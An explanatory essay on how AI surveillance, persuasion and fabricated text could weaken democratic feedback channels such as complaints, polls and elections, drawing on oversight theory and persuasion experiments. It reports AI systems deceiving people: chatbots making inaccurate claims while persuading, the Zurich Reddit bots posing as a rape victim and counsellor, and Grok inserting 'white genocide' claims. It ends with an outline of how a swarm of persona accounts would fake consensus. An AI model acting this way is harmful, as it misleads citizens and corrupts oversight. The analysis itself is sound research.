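# AI Surveillance, Persuasion and the Feedback Channels of Democracy

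## How democracies learn that power is being abused

Voters in a representative democracy give power to elected officials, who delegate much of it to ministries, police forces, hospitals and local governments. The people who grant the power see little of how others use it. Legislators cannot sit in on every benefits hearing or read every hospital's waiting list, and voters have even less time. Both depend on news from people who were there, such as patients, taxpayers, junior officials and reporters. A feedback channel is any route, such as a complaints office or an election, by which the public's experience or opinion of those in power reaches an institution that can act on it.

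Artificial intelligence could interfere with these channels. Cheaper surveillance may frighten people out of speaking, persuasive software may change what they think is worth complaining about, and automated text may drown out or counterfeit what they say. A language model is an AI system trained to produce text, such as those behind chatbots. It can write thousands of differently worded letters, comments or survey answers at very little cost, and it can also read and sort them. How much damage this could do depends on how the channels work, which political scientists began studying decades before chatbots existed.

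### Patrols and alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) divides legislative oversight into two kinds. In police-patrol oversight, the legislature examines a sample of what agencies do, on its own initiative, to catch and discourage violations. In fire-alarm oversight, the legislature responds to complaints from outsiders instead of inspecting routinely. It sets up rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, accuse it of departing from the legislature's aims, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or the legislature itself.

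The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Oversight Manual* (2026), a handbook for staff of the US Congress, still uses the distinction and gives an example of each. Its example of a patrol is the annual hearings at which appropriations subcommittees question agency heads about their budgets. For an alarm, it uses the events of 2014, when CNN and the inspector general of the Department of Veterans Affairs reported that veterans were waiting a long time for care at some veterans' hospitals and that some had died while waiting. Members of both parties then investigated the department, and Congress passed legislation.

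McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had not lost control of the agencies, even though it patrolled them so little. Patrols take a lot of work, and most of what they find doesn't interest any constituent. *Introduction to the American Political Process*, Magazinnik's 2020 MIT lecture notes, summarizes their case that alarms let legislators shift the work of monitoring to interest groups, spend their own time on matters constituents care about, and take credit for fixing the problem. An agency that expects an alarm may also behave better in advance. Much of public administration works the same way. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) observes that superiors usually investigate an official's case because of a particular sign of a mistake or malfeasance, rather than choosing cases at random.

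Legislatures also look for abuses themselves, without waiting for others to raise an alarm. Selin and Moore (2023) found in *Keeping tabs on the executive* that Congress oversees the executive much more often, and in more ways, than earlier scholars had thought. For some kinds of abuse, active inspection seems to work better than waiting for alarms. In a randomised experiment in 608 Indonesian villages, Benjamin Olken found that central audits controlled corruption in building projects more effectively than grassroots monitoring did. But no government can audit everything, so it needs some way of knowing where to look.

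### The channels

The public communicates with those in power mostly through seven channels. They differ in who speaks, who can respond, and how much effort, money or risk it takes to use them.

| Channel | Who sends the signal | Who can act on it | Cost to the sender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaints | People whom an office has treated badly | The office, an ombudsman, a legislator, a court | Time, paperwork, sometimes fear of reprisal |
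| Whistleblowing | Insiders | Inspectors, legislators, prosecutors, the press | Possibly a career |
| The press | Reporters and their sources | Voters, legislators, prosecutors | Reporting time, legal risk, reputation if wrong |
| Protest | Anyone willing to appear in public | Governments, legislators, other citizens | Time, exposure, possible arrest |
| Public comment | People and groups with a view on a proposed rule | The agency writing the rule, later the courts | Time and some expertise |
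| Polls | People whom a pollster selects | Politicians and parties | A few minutes |
| Elections | Voters | The voters themselves | A trip to the polling place |

The channels pass information to one another. Selin and Moore open their article with a case from July 2019, when the news organisation ProPublica revealed a secret Facebook group in which US Border Patrol agents joked about the deaths of migrants. For a story like this, a reporter usually needs a source who has seen the material, and legislators and voters can react only after the story is published. Polls are unusual because the pollster chooses whom to ask, so they can include people who would never file a complaint. Elections carry the heaviest sanction but convey the least detail, because a single vote covers everything an incumbent did, including things the voter never heard about.

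### What published audits did in Brazil

The best-known test of whether such information disciplines officials comes from Brazil. In 2003 the federal government began auditing how municipalities had spent federal money, choosing them by a public lottery held alongside the national lottery draws. Municipalities with fewer than 450,000 inhabitants, about 92 percent of the total, were eligible. Ten to fifteen auditors spent roughly ten days in each place checking accounts, inspecting public works and hearing complaints from residents. In one town in Bahia they found that the mayor's government had paid R$5 million for a road that should have cost about R$1 million, and it later emerged that the contractor had given the mayor's family an apartment. The audit agency posted a summary of each report online and sent it to the media.

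*Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (Ferraz and Finan, 2008) used the audit lottery as a natural experiment. Of 373 municipalities whose mayors could run for re-election in October 2004, 205 were audited before the election and 168 afterwards, so chance decided which voters learned the findings in time. The study counted the violations in each report (rigged procurement, diverted funds, inflated invoices) and compared mayors with equally bad records in the two groups.

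Across all mayors, re-election rates were 3.6 percentage points lower with early audits, a difference well within the range of chance. An effect appears when mayors are grouped by the number of violations auditors found. Publication before the vote cut the chance of re-election by 7 points, or 17 percent, for mayors with two violations, and by almost 14 points for those with three. In towns with a local radio station, it cut the chance by 11 points for mayors with two violations and raised it by 17 points for those with a clean report. This pattern fits voters who already assumed some corruption and adjusted in either direction when the audits found more or less than they expected.

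J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, describes the comparison group in its summary, *Politicians, Publicly-Released Audits of Corruption, and Electoral Outcomes in Brazil*. In these towns, where audits came only after the election, re-election rates hardly varied with the level of corruption. The towns held elections as usual, but the results carried almost no information about which mayors were stealing.

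The evidence has two weaknesses. Ferraz and Finan had no direct proof that voters heard about the reports, only newspaper accounts. In one, from a small town in Alagoas, the challenger publicised the audit with pamphlets and a large screen downtown and won by 200 votes. The lottery also did not assign radio stations, so towns with radio may differ in other ways, although the estimates held up when the researchers allowed for several of these. Later studies of the same audits are consistent with these findings. *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (Ferraz and Finan, 2011) found that mayors who could be re-elected misappropriated 27 percent fewer resources than mayors who could not, and *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption* estimates that corruption was about 8 percent lower in municipalities that had been audited before.

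The result from Brazil does not hold everywhere. In *Voter information campaigns and political accountability*, Dunning, Grossman and colleagues (2019) pooled seven randomised trials in six countries, with the analysis fixed in advance, and found no evidence overall that typical nonpartisan information campaigns change how people vote. EGAP's *Metaketa I*, a brief on the same trials, reports effects close to zero for both good and bad news. One plausible reason for the difference is that Brazil's findings came from a federal agency with documentary evidence, and that radio hosts and rival candidates had their own motives for spreading them. If so, information often needs a source people believe and someone with a reason to repeat it before it changes votes.

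### When a complaint deserves belief

The weak point of fire-alarm oversight in general is that the alarms may not be believed, because the people who sound them have interests of their own. Bawn (1994) points out in *Bureaucratic Accountability for Regulatory Decisions* that fire alarms are by definition groups that the agency's decisions affect, so their reports are not necessarily credible.

*Designing Bureaucratic Accountability* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) models when a legislator can learn from an informed outsider who may lie. The legislator must choose between the existing policy and an agency's proposal without knowing which is closer to what she wants. The outsider knows, and tells her that the proposal is either "better" or "worse". An independent verifier then reveals the truth with probability *v*, and an outsider caught lying incurs a penalty *t*, so the expected penalty for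 lying is *t* × *v*. The legislator can also spend resources to investigate for herself before she decides.

Four things help her learn from the message:

- a penalty for lying
- a costly action that she can observe an informed person taking
- a likelihood that the outsider wants the same outcome as she does
- a chance that someone will verify the message

Outside a few extreme cases, none of these four is necessary or sufficient. If all four are missing, she learns nothing, and unless she has the means to investigate for herself, delegating power to the agency amounts to giving it away. Even when there is a penalty for lying, she cannot conclude that the outsider told the truth. She can conclude only that any lie must have been worth the penalty, which rules out lies told for small gains.

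The second item is costly signalling, the idea that an action requiring effort or risk is informative because a person with little at stake would not have bothered. In the model the agency makes the effort, by proposing a new policy, but the logic also applies to a complainant. Suppose the time, trouble and risk of filing a complaint add up to *c*. Someone with a real grievance expects a benefit *G* from complaining, and someone without one expects a smaller benefit *g*. The complaint separates the two only if *g* < *c* < *G*. When *c* drops below *g*, both complain and the reader cannot tell them apart, and when *c* rises above *G*, neither complains.

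Legislatures often adjust this cost. In the United States, Lupia and McCubbins note, a citizen who wants to take an agency to federal court must generally show harm to their own interests, but several statutes, particularly environmental ones, let more people sue, and some agencies have set up offices that help consumers pay for a challenge. Language models lower *c* for anyone who wants to produce text in bulk. Surveillance raises it for real complainants, who have jobs and families to worry about, but not for invented ones.

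Legislators believe established interest groups largely because the groups' reputations are at stake. Groups compete for a few minutes of a legislator's time, and one that misleads her may not get in again. Bawn points out that shared preferences seldom make a group credible in regulatory disputes, because the groups on either side usually want something more extreme than Congress does. She also notes that an unorganised interest has no reputation to protect. A legislator therefore has reason to believe a letter from an unknown citizen mainly if it took effort to write or somebody might check its claims.

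Cameron and Gordon (2021), in *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability*, are more wary than Lupia and McCubbins about what alarms can achieve. They call the people who raise alarms sentinels, and ask what each kind of sentinel would never report. Students complain when a grade is too low but never when it is too high, and an agency's clients likewise report benefits wrongly refused but not benefits wrongly paid. An association of civil engineers will always declare the country's bridges to be in poor shape, so voters learn little from its warnings, though its silence might be good news. A sentinel with extreme views may sound the alarm so often that the people in charge stop listening. Hopenhayn and Lohmann (1996), in *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies*, conclude that where outside information is lopsided, political control will be lopsided too.

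Cameron and Gordon see great value in alarms from election challengers, who have a strong incentive to look for an incumbent's mistakes, but only if voters can verify the charge with almost no effort. Otherwise, the incumbent can dismiss the charge as fake, and voters will often disregard it.

### From noticing to acting

A signal has to get through six steps before it does any good.

1. Someone notices. A patient sees that the appointment never comes, or a clerk sees two sets of waiting lists.
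2. That person judges it to be wrong. People who believe that long waits are normal, or deserved, have nothing to report.
3. The person speaks, by complaining, leaking, marching or answering a pollster honestly. Fear does its damage at this step: the chilling effect is people's withdrawal from lawful speech or action because they think someone is watching them.
4. The message stands out among others. One true letter in a pile of ten thousand may be as good as unsent, and fabricated comments can make the pile.
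5. Someone with authority, or a machine working for that person, reads it and understands what it alleges.
6. The institution acts. Hall and Miler (2008) observed that scholars knew far less about when individual legislators choose to intervene than about the procedures that allow them to.

If signals have an 80 percent chance of surviving each step they reach, only about 26 percent survive all six. A channel must therefore perform very well at every step to perform well overall, and modest interference at two or three steps can stop more signals than one would expect from looking at each step alone.

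### What an alarm is worth: an illustrative calculation

The numbers in this example are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any channel. Suppose an oversight body believes that 10 percent of the offices it supervises are abusing their power. An alarm has a 60 percent chance of reaching the body when there is abuse, and a mistaken or malicious alarm has a 5 percent chance of reaching it when there is none. An alarm is therefore 12 times as likely when there is abuse as when there is not, and this ratio (60 ÷ 5) is called its likelihood ratio.

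Bayes's rule, the standard method for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by that ratio, which here is 12. The prior odds of abuse are 1 to 9, so after an alarm they are 12 to 9, or a probability of 57 percent. Counting offices gives the same answer. Among 1,000 offices, 60 of the 100 abusive ones set off an alarm, as do 45 of the 900 honest ones, so 60 of the 105 alarms the body receives are genuine. The absence of an alarm lowers the probability of abuse from 10 percent to about 4.5 percent, since only 40 of the 895 quiet offices are abusive.

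| State of the channel | Alarm if abuse | Alarm if no abuse | Likelihood ratio | Chance of abuse after an alarm | Chance of abuse after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 60% | 5% | 12 | 57% | 4.5% |
| Fear | 15% | 5% | 3 | 25% | 9% |
| Fabrication | 80% | 50% | 1.6 | 15% | 4.3% |
| Capture | 5% | 5% | 1 | 10% | 10% |

In the second row, fear keeps most witnesses quiet. An alarm raises the estimate only to 25 percent, and silence, which used to be reassuring, leaves it at 9 percent, almost where it started. In the third row, someone fabricates complaints against honest and abusive offices alike. The 1,000 offices produce 530 alarms, of which 80 are genuine, so an alarm raises the estimate only to 15 percent.

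Fear and fabrication do different kinds of harm. Under fabrication, 80 abusive offices trigger an alarm, up from 60, so a body that could easily check every alarm would catch more abuse than in the first row. But an inspector with time for only 100 visits finds about 15 abusive offices when fabrication has flooded the channel, compared with about 57 when the channel works. Better checking can repair much of that harm. It does far less against fear, because 85 of the 100 abusive offices trigger no alarm, and finding them means going back to patrols.

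Many weak complaints can together provide strong evidence if the complainants are independent of each other. If the estimated probability of abuse starts at 10 percent, two independent complaints, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, have a combined ratio of 9 and raise the estimate to 50 percent. A third raises it to 75 percent. A thousand letters secretly written by one person deserve no more weight than one letter, and an office that counts them as independent complaints will badly overestimate the probability of abuse.

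Fear and fabrication both cause degradation, which is a loss of information in a channel from any cause, whether or not anyone controls the result. Rumours of surveillance can degrade a channel, and so can a broken web form. A channel is captured when an interested party sets its output regardless of what has happened. In the last row of the table, which shows a captured channel, the alarm is equally likely with and without abuse. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the oversight body's estimate of the probability of abuse stays at 10 percent, as it would with any other pair of equal figures. Capture is thus one form of degradation, but an observer who sees only the output may be unable to tell whether a channel is captured, degraded in some other way, or working properly.

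The table also assumes that the oversight body knows whether people are afraid to complain and whether complaints are being fabricated. If it still relies on the first row when fear keeps people silent, it will put the risk of abuse at 4.5 percent when the true figure is 9 percent. If it does so during a flood of fabricated complaints, it will treat them as 57 percent likely to be right when the true figure is 15 percent.

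## AI persuasion and what citizens come to believe about those in power

People complain when they believe something wrong has happened and that a particular person or office is responsible. A patient who has waited nine months for an operation may complain to the hospital or to her representative if she thinks the hospital broke its own rules. If she thinks nine months is normal, she will stay silent. If she thinks immigrants have filled the beds, she will be angry at people who have no control over the waiting list.

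Anyone who can shift such beliefs can change what an oversight body hears without blocking any letters. In the earlier example, abuse has a 60 percent chance of setting off an alarm. If persuasion halved that chance, the likelihood ratio would fall from 12 to 6. The probability of abuse given an alarm would then fall from 57 to 40 percent, and the probability of abuse given no alarm would rise from 4.5 to 7.6 percent.

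Fear distorts measures of public discontent in a similar way, but frightened people still know they have a grievance, and an anonymous poll might detect it. A patient who has been persuaded that her treatment was normal will honestly tell the pollster she is satisfied. Persuasion can also give people new grievances, whether or not they are justified. A chatbot might convince people that an honest official is corrupt, or tell the patient about a legal limit on waiting times that she had never heard of.

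### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the United Kingdom, using 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement on a 100-point scale, chatted for an average of nine minutes with a model instructed to move them towards a set position, and then rated the statement again. Their final opinions differed by an average of 9.4 points from those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

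They then varied the model, its training and its instructions to find out what made the difference.

| What the researchers changed | Gain in persuasion (points) |
|---|---|
| A conversation instead of a 200-word message | 2.9 to 3.6 |
| The March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to argue with facts and evidence | 2.3 |
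| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Personalising the argument | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about equal in scale and differed mainly in post-training, the training a model gets after it has learned to produce text. For the third row, the researchers trained a separate model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. The chatbot drafted several replies at each turn and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This method raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Restrictions that large companies place on their own models would therefore not stop a determined group with a modest budget from building a chatbot this persuasive.

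The small gain from personalisation is surprising, given how much people have worried about it. Microtargeting, which means tailoring a political message to an individual or a small group, became notorious after Cambridge Analytica scraped data on 50 million Facebook users to target political advertisements in 2016. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, point out that language models may remove the once great burden of profiling people and writing to each of them. But Hackenburg and colleagues gave models people's starting opinions, their reasons and, in some versions, their age, gender and party, and no method gained more than 1 point. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that tailored messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Summerfield, Argyle and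 colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, reviewed three earlier trials and found no significant benefit in any of them. An argument that works on one person seems to work about as well on most others. Personal data could still help a campaign choose whom to approach.

The most persuasive models filled their messages with checkable claims, and this made them less accurate. Overall, 81 percent of the claims were accurate, but when the newer GPT-4o was told to argue with facts, only 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a chatbot combining all the most effective methods would shift opinions by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points among people who disagreed at first, and that nearly 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate. The errors seem to be a by-product of producing so many claims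 rather than a source of persuasion, because one model became no more convincing when the researchers told it to make up information.

Newer models can also persuade better than skilled people. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in text chats on British policy issues. AI moved opinions 8.2 points further than ordinary online workers, 5.9 points further than professional canvassers, and 4.6 points further than elite debaters, who included four world champions. The debaters had chosen the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. AI's advantage seems to come from writing more, since it wrote 294 words per reply and the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching.

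The people being persuaded were poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that the persuader had lied. The chatbots made an average of 37 checkable claims in a quarter of an hour, whereas Cameron and Gordon had in mind an accusation that is easy to verify. That is far more claims than voters can check, whether the chatbot is accusing an official or defending one.

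### Voters and candidates

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion on voters before real elections. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 presidential election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the effect at about 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale of candidate preference, and estimates that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The effect was largest among voters who opposed the chatbot's candidate. According to 404 Media's *Scientists Are Increasingly Worried AI Will Sway Elections*, the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

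The effects were larger in Canada and Poland, where the researchers ran similar experiments with 1,530 and 2,118 people before the 2025 elections. *Studies* (2025), a news report in The Star, says that David Rand, one of the senior researchers, said roughly one in ten respondents there switched their vote. Some of the figures behind such statements compare people who talked to rival chatbots, which makes each chatbot's effect look bigger. Canadians who talked to the chatbot supporting Mark Carney were 8.4 percentage points more likely to choose him than those who talked to the one supporting Pierre Poilievre, but 5.0 points more likely than they had been before the chat.

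The pro-Poilievre chatbot raised the share of participants choosing Poilievre by 7.2 points when it could use facts and evidence, and by 2.5 points when it was told to avoid them. Vargiu and Nai note that across countries and models, chatbots promoting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those promoting left-leaning ones, even though all were told to be truthful.

How long such changes last is less certain. When Lin and colleagues contacted the American participants again more than a month later, about a third of each person's initial change in candidate preference remained. The figure would fall to a quarter if everyone who did not reply had reverted completely. A direct comparison of the two groups at that point gave a similar estimate, but it was too imprecise to rule out no effect. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia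 (2025) notes, and had agreed to take part, neither of which a campaign can assume of voters.

### From policies and candidates to wrongdoing

Most of these experiments measured agreement with policies or preferences between candidates. A complaints office depends on whether a person who sees a falsified waiting list considers it an abuse, blames the right office and thinks it worth reporting. People can change their minds about a policy such as a tax and still view misconduct such as bribery as they did before.

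Experiments on conspiracy theories come closer, because many such theories accuse the powerful of crimes. Summerfield and colleagues describe an experiment in which three rounds of conversation with a language model reduced belief in theories such as the claim that the US government plotted the 9/11 attacks by up to 20 percent, an effect that could last two months. Hackenburg and colleagues cite later work in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs. Conversation can therefore weaken or strengthen a belief that a government did something terrible. But when an accusation is false, the evidence supports the chatbot's case against it, and people who are persuaded end up better informed. People may be harder to talk out of a true accusation, particularly if they saw the abuse themselves.

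Some messages in the American election experiment show how a chatbot might defend someone against an accusation. In one, the pro-Trump chatbot conceded that Trump's legal challenges had "cast a shadow" over him, but suggested that trust can also come from knowing what a leader will do. It then asked whether the election system deserved the voter's trust. The pro-Harris chatbot praised Harris as transparent and said this made it easier for citizens to hold her to account. The automated fact-checker gave that message zero out of 100 for accuracy.

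Conversations about the candidates' personalities, including their integrity, moved voters less than conversations about policy did. This weakly suggests that people's judgements of character are harder to shift. Researchers could test this directly by showing people a documented case of misconduct, having a chatbot defend the official, and then asking whether they considered the conduct an abuse and would report it.

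### The Reddit experiment

Researchers at the University of Zurich tried to measure AI persuasion outside a survey, among unwitting users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Over several months, they used multiple accounts to post AI-written comments without telling the users, the moderators or Reddit. The moderators revealed the experiment in April 2025, as described in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

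The accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. The bots also had access to each poster's gender, age, location, ethnicity and political orientation, inferred from earlier posts. According to Notebookcheck, the moderators accused the researchers of switching to this personalised approach after the university's ethics commission had approved a different one. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the AI in its instructions that the users had given informed consent.

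A draft of the findings reported that the AI comments were three to six times as persuasive as human ones, judged by how often people marked their view as changed. It also said that no user had voiced a suspicion that AI might be writing the comments. These results deserve limited weight because people go to this forum to hear opposing arguments, and marking a view as changed takes little effort and doesn't show that the change lasted. The invented life stories may also account for some of the effect.

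The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. They said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, while its ethics commission maintained that the risks were minimal and that suppressing publication would be disproportionate. The researchers later decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. The commission had recommended changes before the experiment, but its advice was not binding. SWI swissinfo.ch reports that the commission plans stricter reviews and will consult online communities before future experiments.

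The experiment may also have damaged the forum. Sara Gilbert, research director of a Cornell University lab that studies online communities, asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the community could serve its purpose without that trust. People who air a grievance online face the same doubt about whether the replies come from humans.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

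In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested hidden persuasion in a field experiment with registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota who had agreed to take part in research. They built a chatbot similar to the popular commercial ones. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for the next eight weeks. In one group, the chatbot argued against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, one of these two groups also had a single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued against their view.

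Eight weeks of hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how much opinions vary. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36, about ten times as much. Velez and colleagues also counted how people would have voted on a basic income of $1,500 a month. Hidden persuasion moved about 1 percent of votes, an estimate that chance could easily explain, and the open conversation moved 21 percent.

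The hidden version did so little partly because the subject seldom came up. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people in that group never encountered it, even though the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. The short mentions also had little effect. People with more than twice as many persuasive conversations changed their views no more than the others, and the estimated effect on those who received at least one was only 0.068 standard deviations. A biased assistant can persuade people when they are actually discussing the subject. In a separate test, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it. Opinions shifted by 0.17 standard deviations, and more than half of that shift remained three weeks later.

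People in the hidden-persuasion group were also somewhat more likely to find the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

This is the best evidence so far against the idea that a company could quietly change a country's opinions through its chatbot. It covers only one issue, though, and few people feel strongly about it. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on more polarised issues, but they changed only the chatbot's instructions, and a company could also train a model to be more persuasive.

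People with a grievance may be easier to reach, because they may bring up the subject themselves. A patient who asks an assistant whether nine months is a normal wait for an operation has started the kind of conversation that rarely arose with the chatbot in this experiment. How often this happens is unclear. Velez and colleagues cite figures from the AI company Anthropic for one week of September 2026, when 0.51 percent of US conversations with its chatbot Claude concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. Politics, public policy and social issues together came up in 5.75 percent. These figures might not include questions like the patient's, which may not be classed as political.

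### How far a shift in opinion carries

An effect measured in an experiment applies only to the people who had the conversation. To estimate its effect on an election, one has to multiply it by the share of voters reached and by the share of the effect that lasts. Suppose a campaign gets 5 percent of voters to chat with its bot, each chat shifts a voter by 4 points, and a third of the shift survives until polling day:

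0.05 × 4 × 1/3 ≈ 0.07 points

The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters by about four points. Even on the generous assumption that each point on that scale equals one percentage point of the vote, the result would be about 6,700 votes in an electorate of 10 million, which could decide a very close election but hardly any other.

The table compares this with other assumptions. The reach figures are invented. The rest come from the experiments above, some of them rounded, except that the last row assumes no decay.

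| Scenario | Voters reached | Initial shift (points) | Share that lasts | Average shift across all voters (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A campaign's chatbot | 5% | 4 | One third | 0.07 |
| The most persuasive chatbot estimated in 2025 | 5% | 15.9 | One third | 0.27 |
| A chat held 5 to 10 months before the vote | 5% | 12.9 | 15% | 0.10 |
| Hidden persuasion by an assistant that half of voters use | 50% | 1 | All | 0.50 |

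The third row uses the follow-up by Hackenburg and colleagues, who contacted participants again after 5 to 10 months. The effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The assumption that a third of the effect lasts is therefore reasonable for a month but too high for most of a year, unless people have such conversations repeatedly.

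The last row has the weakest persuasion but the largest result, because the owner of a popular assistant already has an audience. The number of people a system reaches may therefore matter more than how persuasive it is. This row is also the least certain, because the true effect could be zero rather than the estimated 1 point, and Velez and colleagues paid their participants to have at least ten conversations a week.

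The average effect of persuasion across all voters can mislead when the outcome depends on only a few people. A hospital that wants no complaints needs to convince only its own patients, and a few hundred of them may be enough. But those patients know what happened to them, so they may be harder to persuade than a voter with a mild opinion about basic income and much less information.

### Rival campaigns and the owners of assistants

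Competing parties can all use persuasive chatbots. If one campaign reaches 5 percent of voters and its rival reaches 4 percent with an equally good chatbot, the net shift in the first example falls from 0.07 points to about 0.01. Voters would hear more arguments from both sides, and might learn something if the arguments were accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that cheap persuasion could also help small charities and grassroots activists compete with better-funded opponents. A badly run local office often has no organised opponent, so competition offers less protection there.

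Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies that build AI systems could decide which positions their models will argue for. This would give them an advantage even if every campaign had equal access to the models. In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. People noticed at once because the claims were so out of place.

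Velez and colleagues give two reasons why subtler attempts would also face obstacles. Users who sense bias may leave, and outsiders can repeatedly ask an assistant the same questions to see whether its answers become more political. Miyazaki and Hall show how such an audit can work on a large scale. They invented voters with different policy views and backgrounds and recorded which of eleven Japanese parties five AI models recommended to them, collecting 36,300 observations in their main study.

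The threat that users will leave works only if they can switch to another assistant. It would do little to restrain a government that required schools and public offices to use one assistant, or that put pressure on every supplier at once. Audits work best when auditors know what to ask. They can find out fairly easily which party an assistant recommends, but it is harder to discover that it describes long waits as normal or fails to mention the ombudsman to people who have a good case. The eight-week experiment did not test such omissions, which would also be less likely to annoy users than an unwanted argument.

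A state may be able to influence a model without owning it or giving it instructions. Summerfield and colleagues found that after initial training on huge collections of text, models broadly reflect the range of political views in that text. If a government controls most of what newspapers and websites publish in a language, the training text from those sources will contain more of the government's version of events than its critics'. Later training can change how the model answers, but it may not supply facts that nobody was allowed to publish. Vargiu and Nai raise a related concern about the election experiments, that persuasion could exploit gaps and imbalances in what models know. This kind of bias needs no secret order, so there may be no change in the assistant's behaviour for an auditor to detect.

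### What campaigns have done with AI

American campaigns have adopted AI quickly. For *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) collected websites, social media posts and emails from 12,977 candidates for federal, state and local office between 2023 and 2025, and used detection software to estimate how much was AI-generated. The amount rose significantly over the period, and campaigns that used AI often did not disclose it. Candidates in states that regulate deceptive AI content in elections used at most modestly less AI, and only in federal races. The researchers also cite the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, for a figure of nearly $80 million spent on broadcasting AI advertisements for the 2026 election cycle.

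Incumbents produced significantly less AI content than challengers. This is mildly encouraging for accountability, because challengers have the strongest reason to publicise an incumbent's failures. But the study measured how much AI content campaigns produced, not whether it changed anyone's mind. Most of this content is also static, while the experiments found the largest effects in conversation. That may be changing, as Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports that political campaigns now use AI to exchange text messages with voters.

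For *Generative Propaganda*, Daepp, Cuevas and colleagues (2025) interviewed 72 people around the 2024 elections in Taiwan and India, including fact-checkers, journalists and officials and, in India, political consultants and influencers. The interviewees saw relatively few deepfakes (realistic AI depictions of things that never happened), although many had expected a flood of them. Indian creators often made their use of AI obvious to reduce the risk of lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and much of their work praised a candidate instead of attacking one. AI also helped people adapt messages to other languages and formats.

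Interviews suggest that fear of lawsuits and embarrassment restrains people who work openly in their own country's politics, though Daepp and colleagues warn that this fear offers little protection against large-scale manipulation from elsewhere. In Taiwan, people trying to counter propaganda saw outright deception as only one part of a wider effort to make certain stories look more common online than they were. AI helps with this by rewording a message so that the copies seem to come from different people. Interviews cannot show how many voters changed their minds.

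## False majorities online and the dismissal of real evidence

People usually judge a hospital or a ministry by what others say and by photographs and recordings, as well as by their own experience. A patient who has waited nine months for an operation might check a local forum to see whether other patients had the same trouble. If dozens of accounts there describe prompt treatment, she may decide that she was unlucky and that complaining is pointless, although nobody has argued with her. If she posts a photograph of beds lined up in a corridor, the hospital may reply that the picture is fake.

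AI makes both tactics easier. One person can use it to run all of those accounts. Because people know that software can produce realistic pictures, the hospital's reply sounds more plausible than it would have ten years ago.

### How an AI swarm would work

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) warns that a single operator could direct a "swarm" of thousands of AI-controlled accounts that behave like separate people. The article is a forecast and an argument for new rules, not a study of a swarm in action. It describes the harms as "conditional claims" that depend on how platforms and governments behave.

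1. Each account has a persistent persona, with its own name, memory and way of talking, so it can become a regular in a community.
2. The accounts infiltrate. Software maps who talks to whom, picks out communities that seem receptive, and adapts each account's slang and arguments to the people there.
3. They adapt to replies. The swarm tracks which posts attract likes and answers, tries many variations, and spreads the ones that work.
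4. They build a synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement produced by many coordinated AI accounts. The same view turns up in different words in groups that usually disagree, and the accounts like each other's posts.
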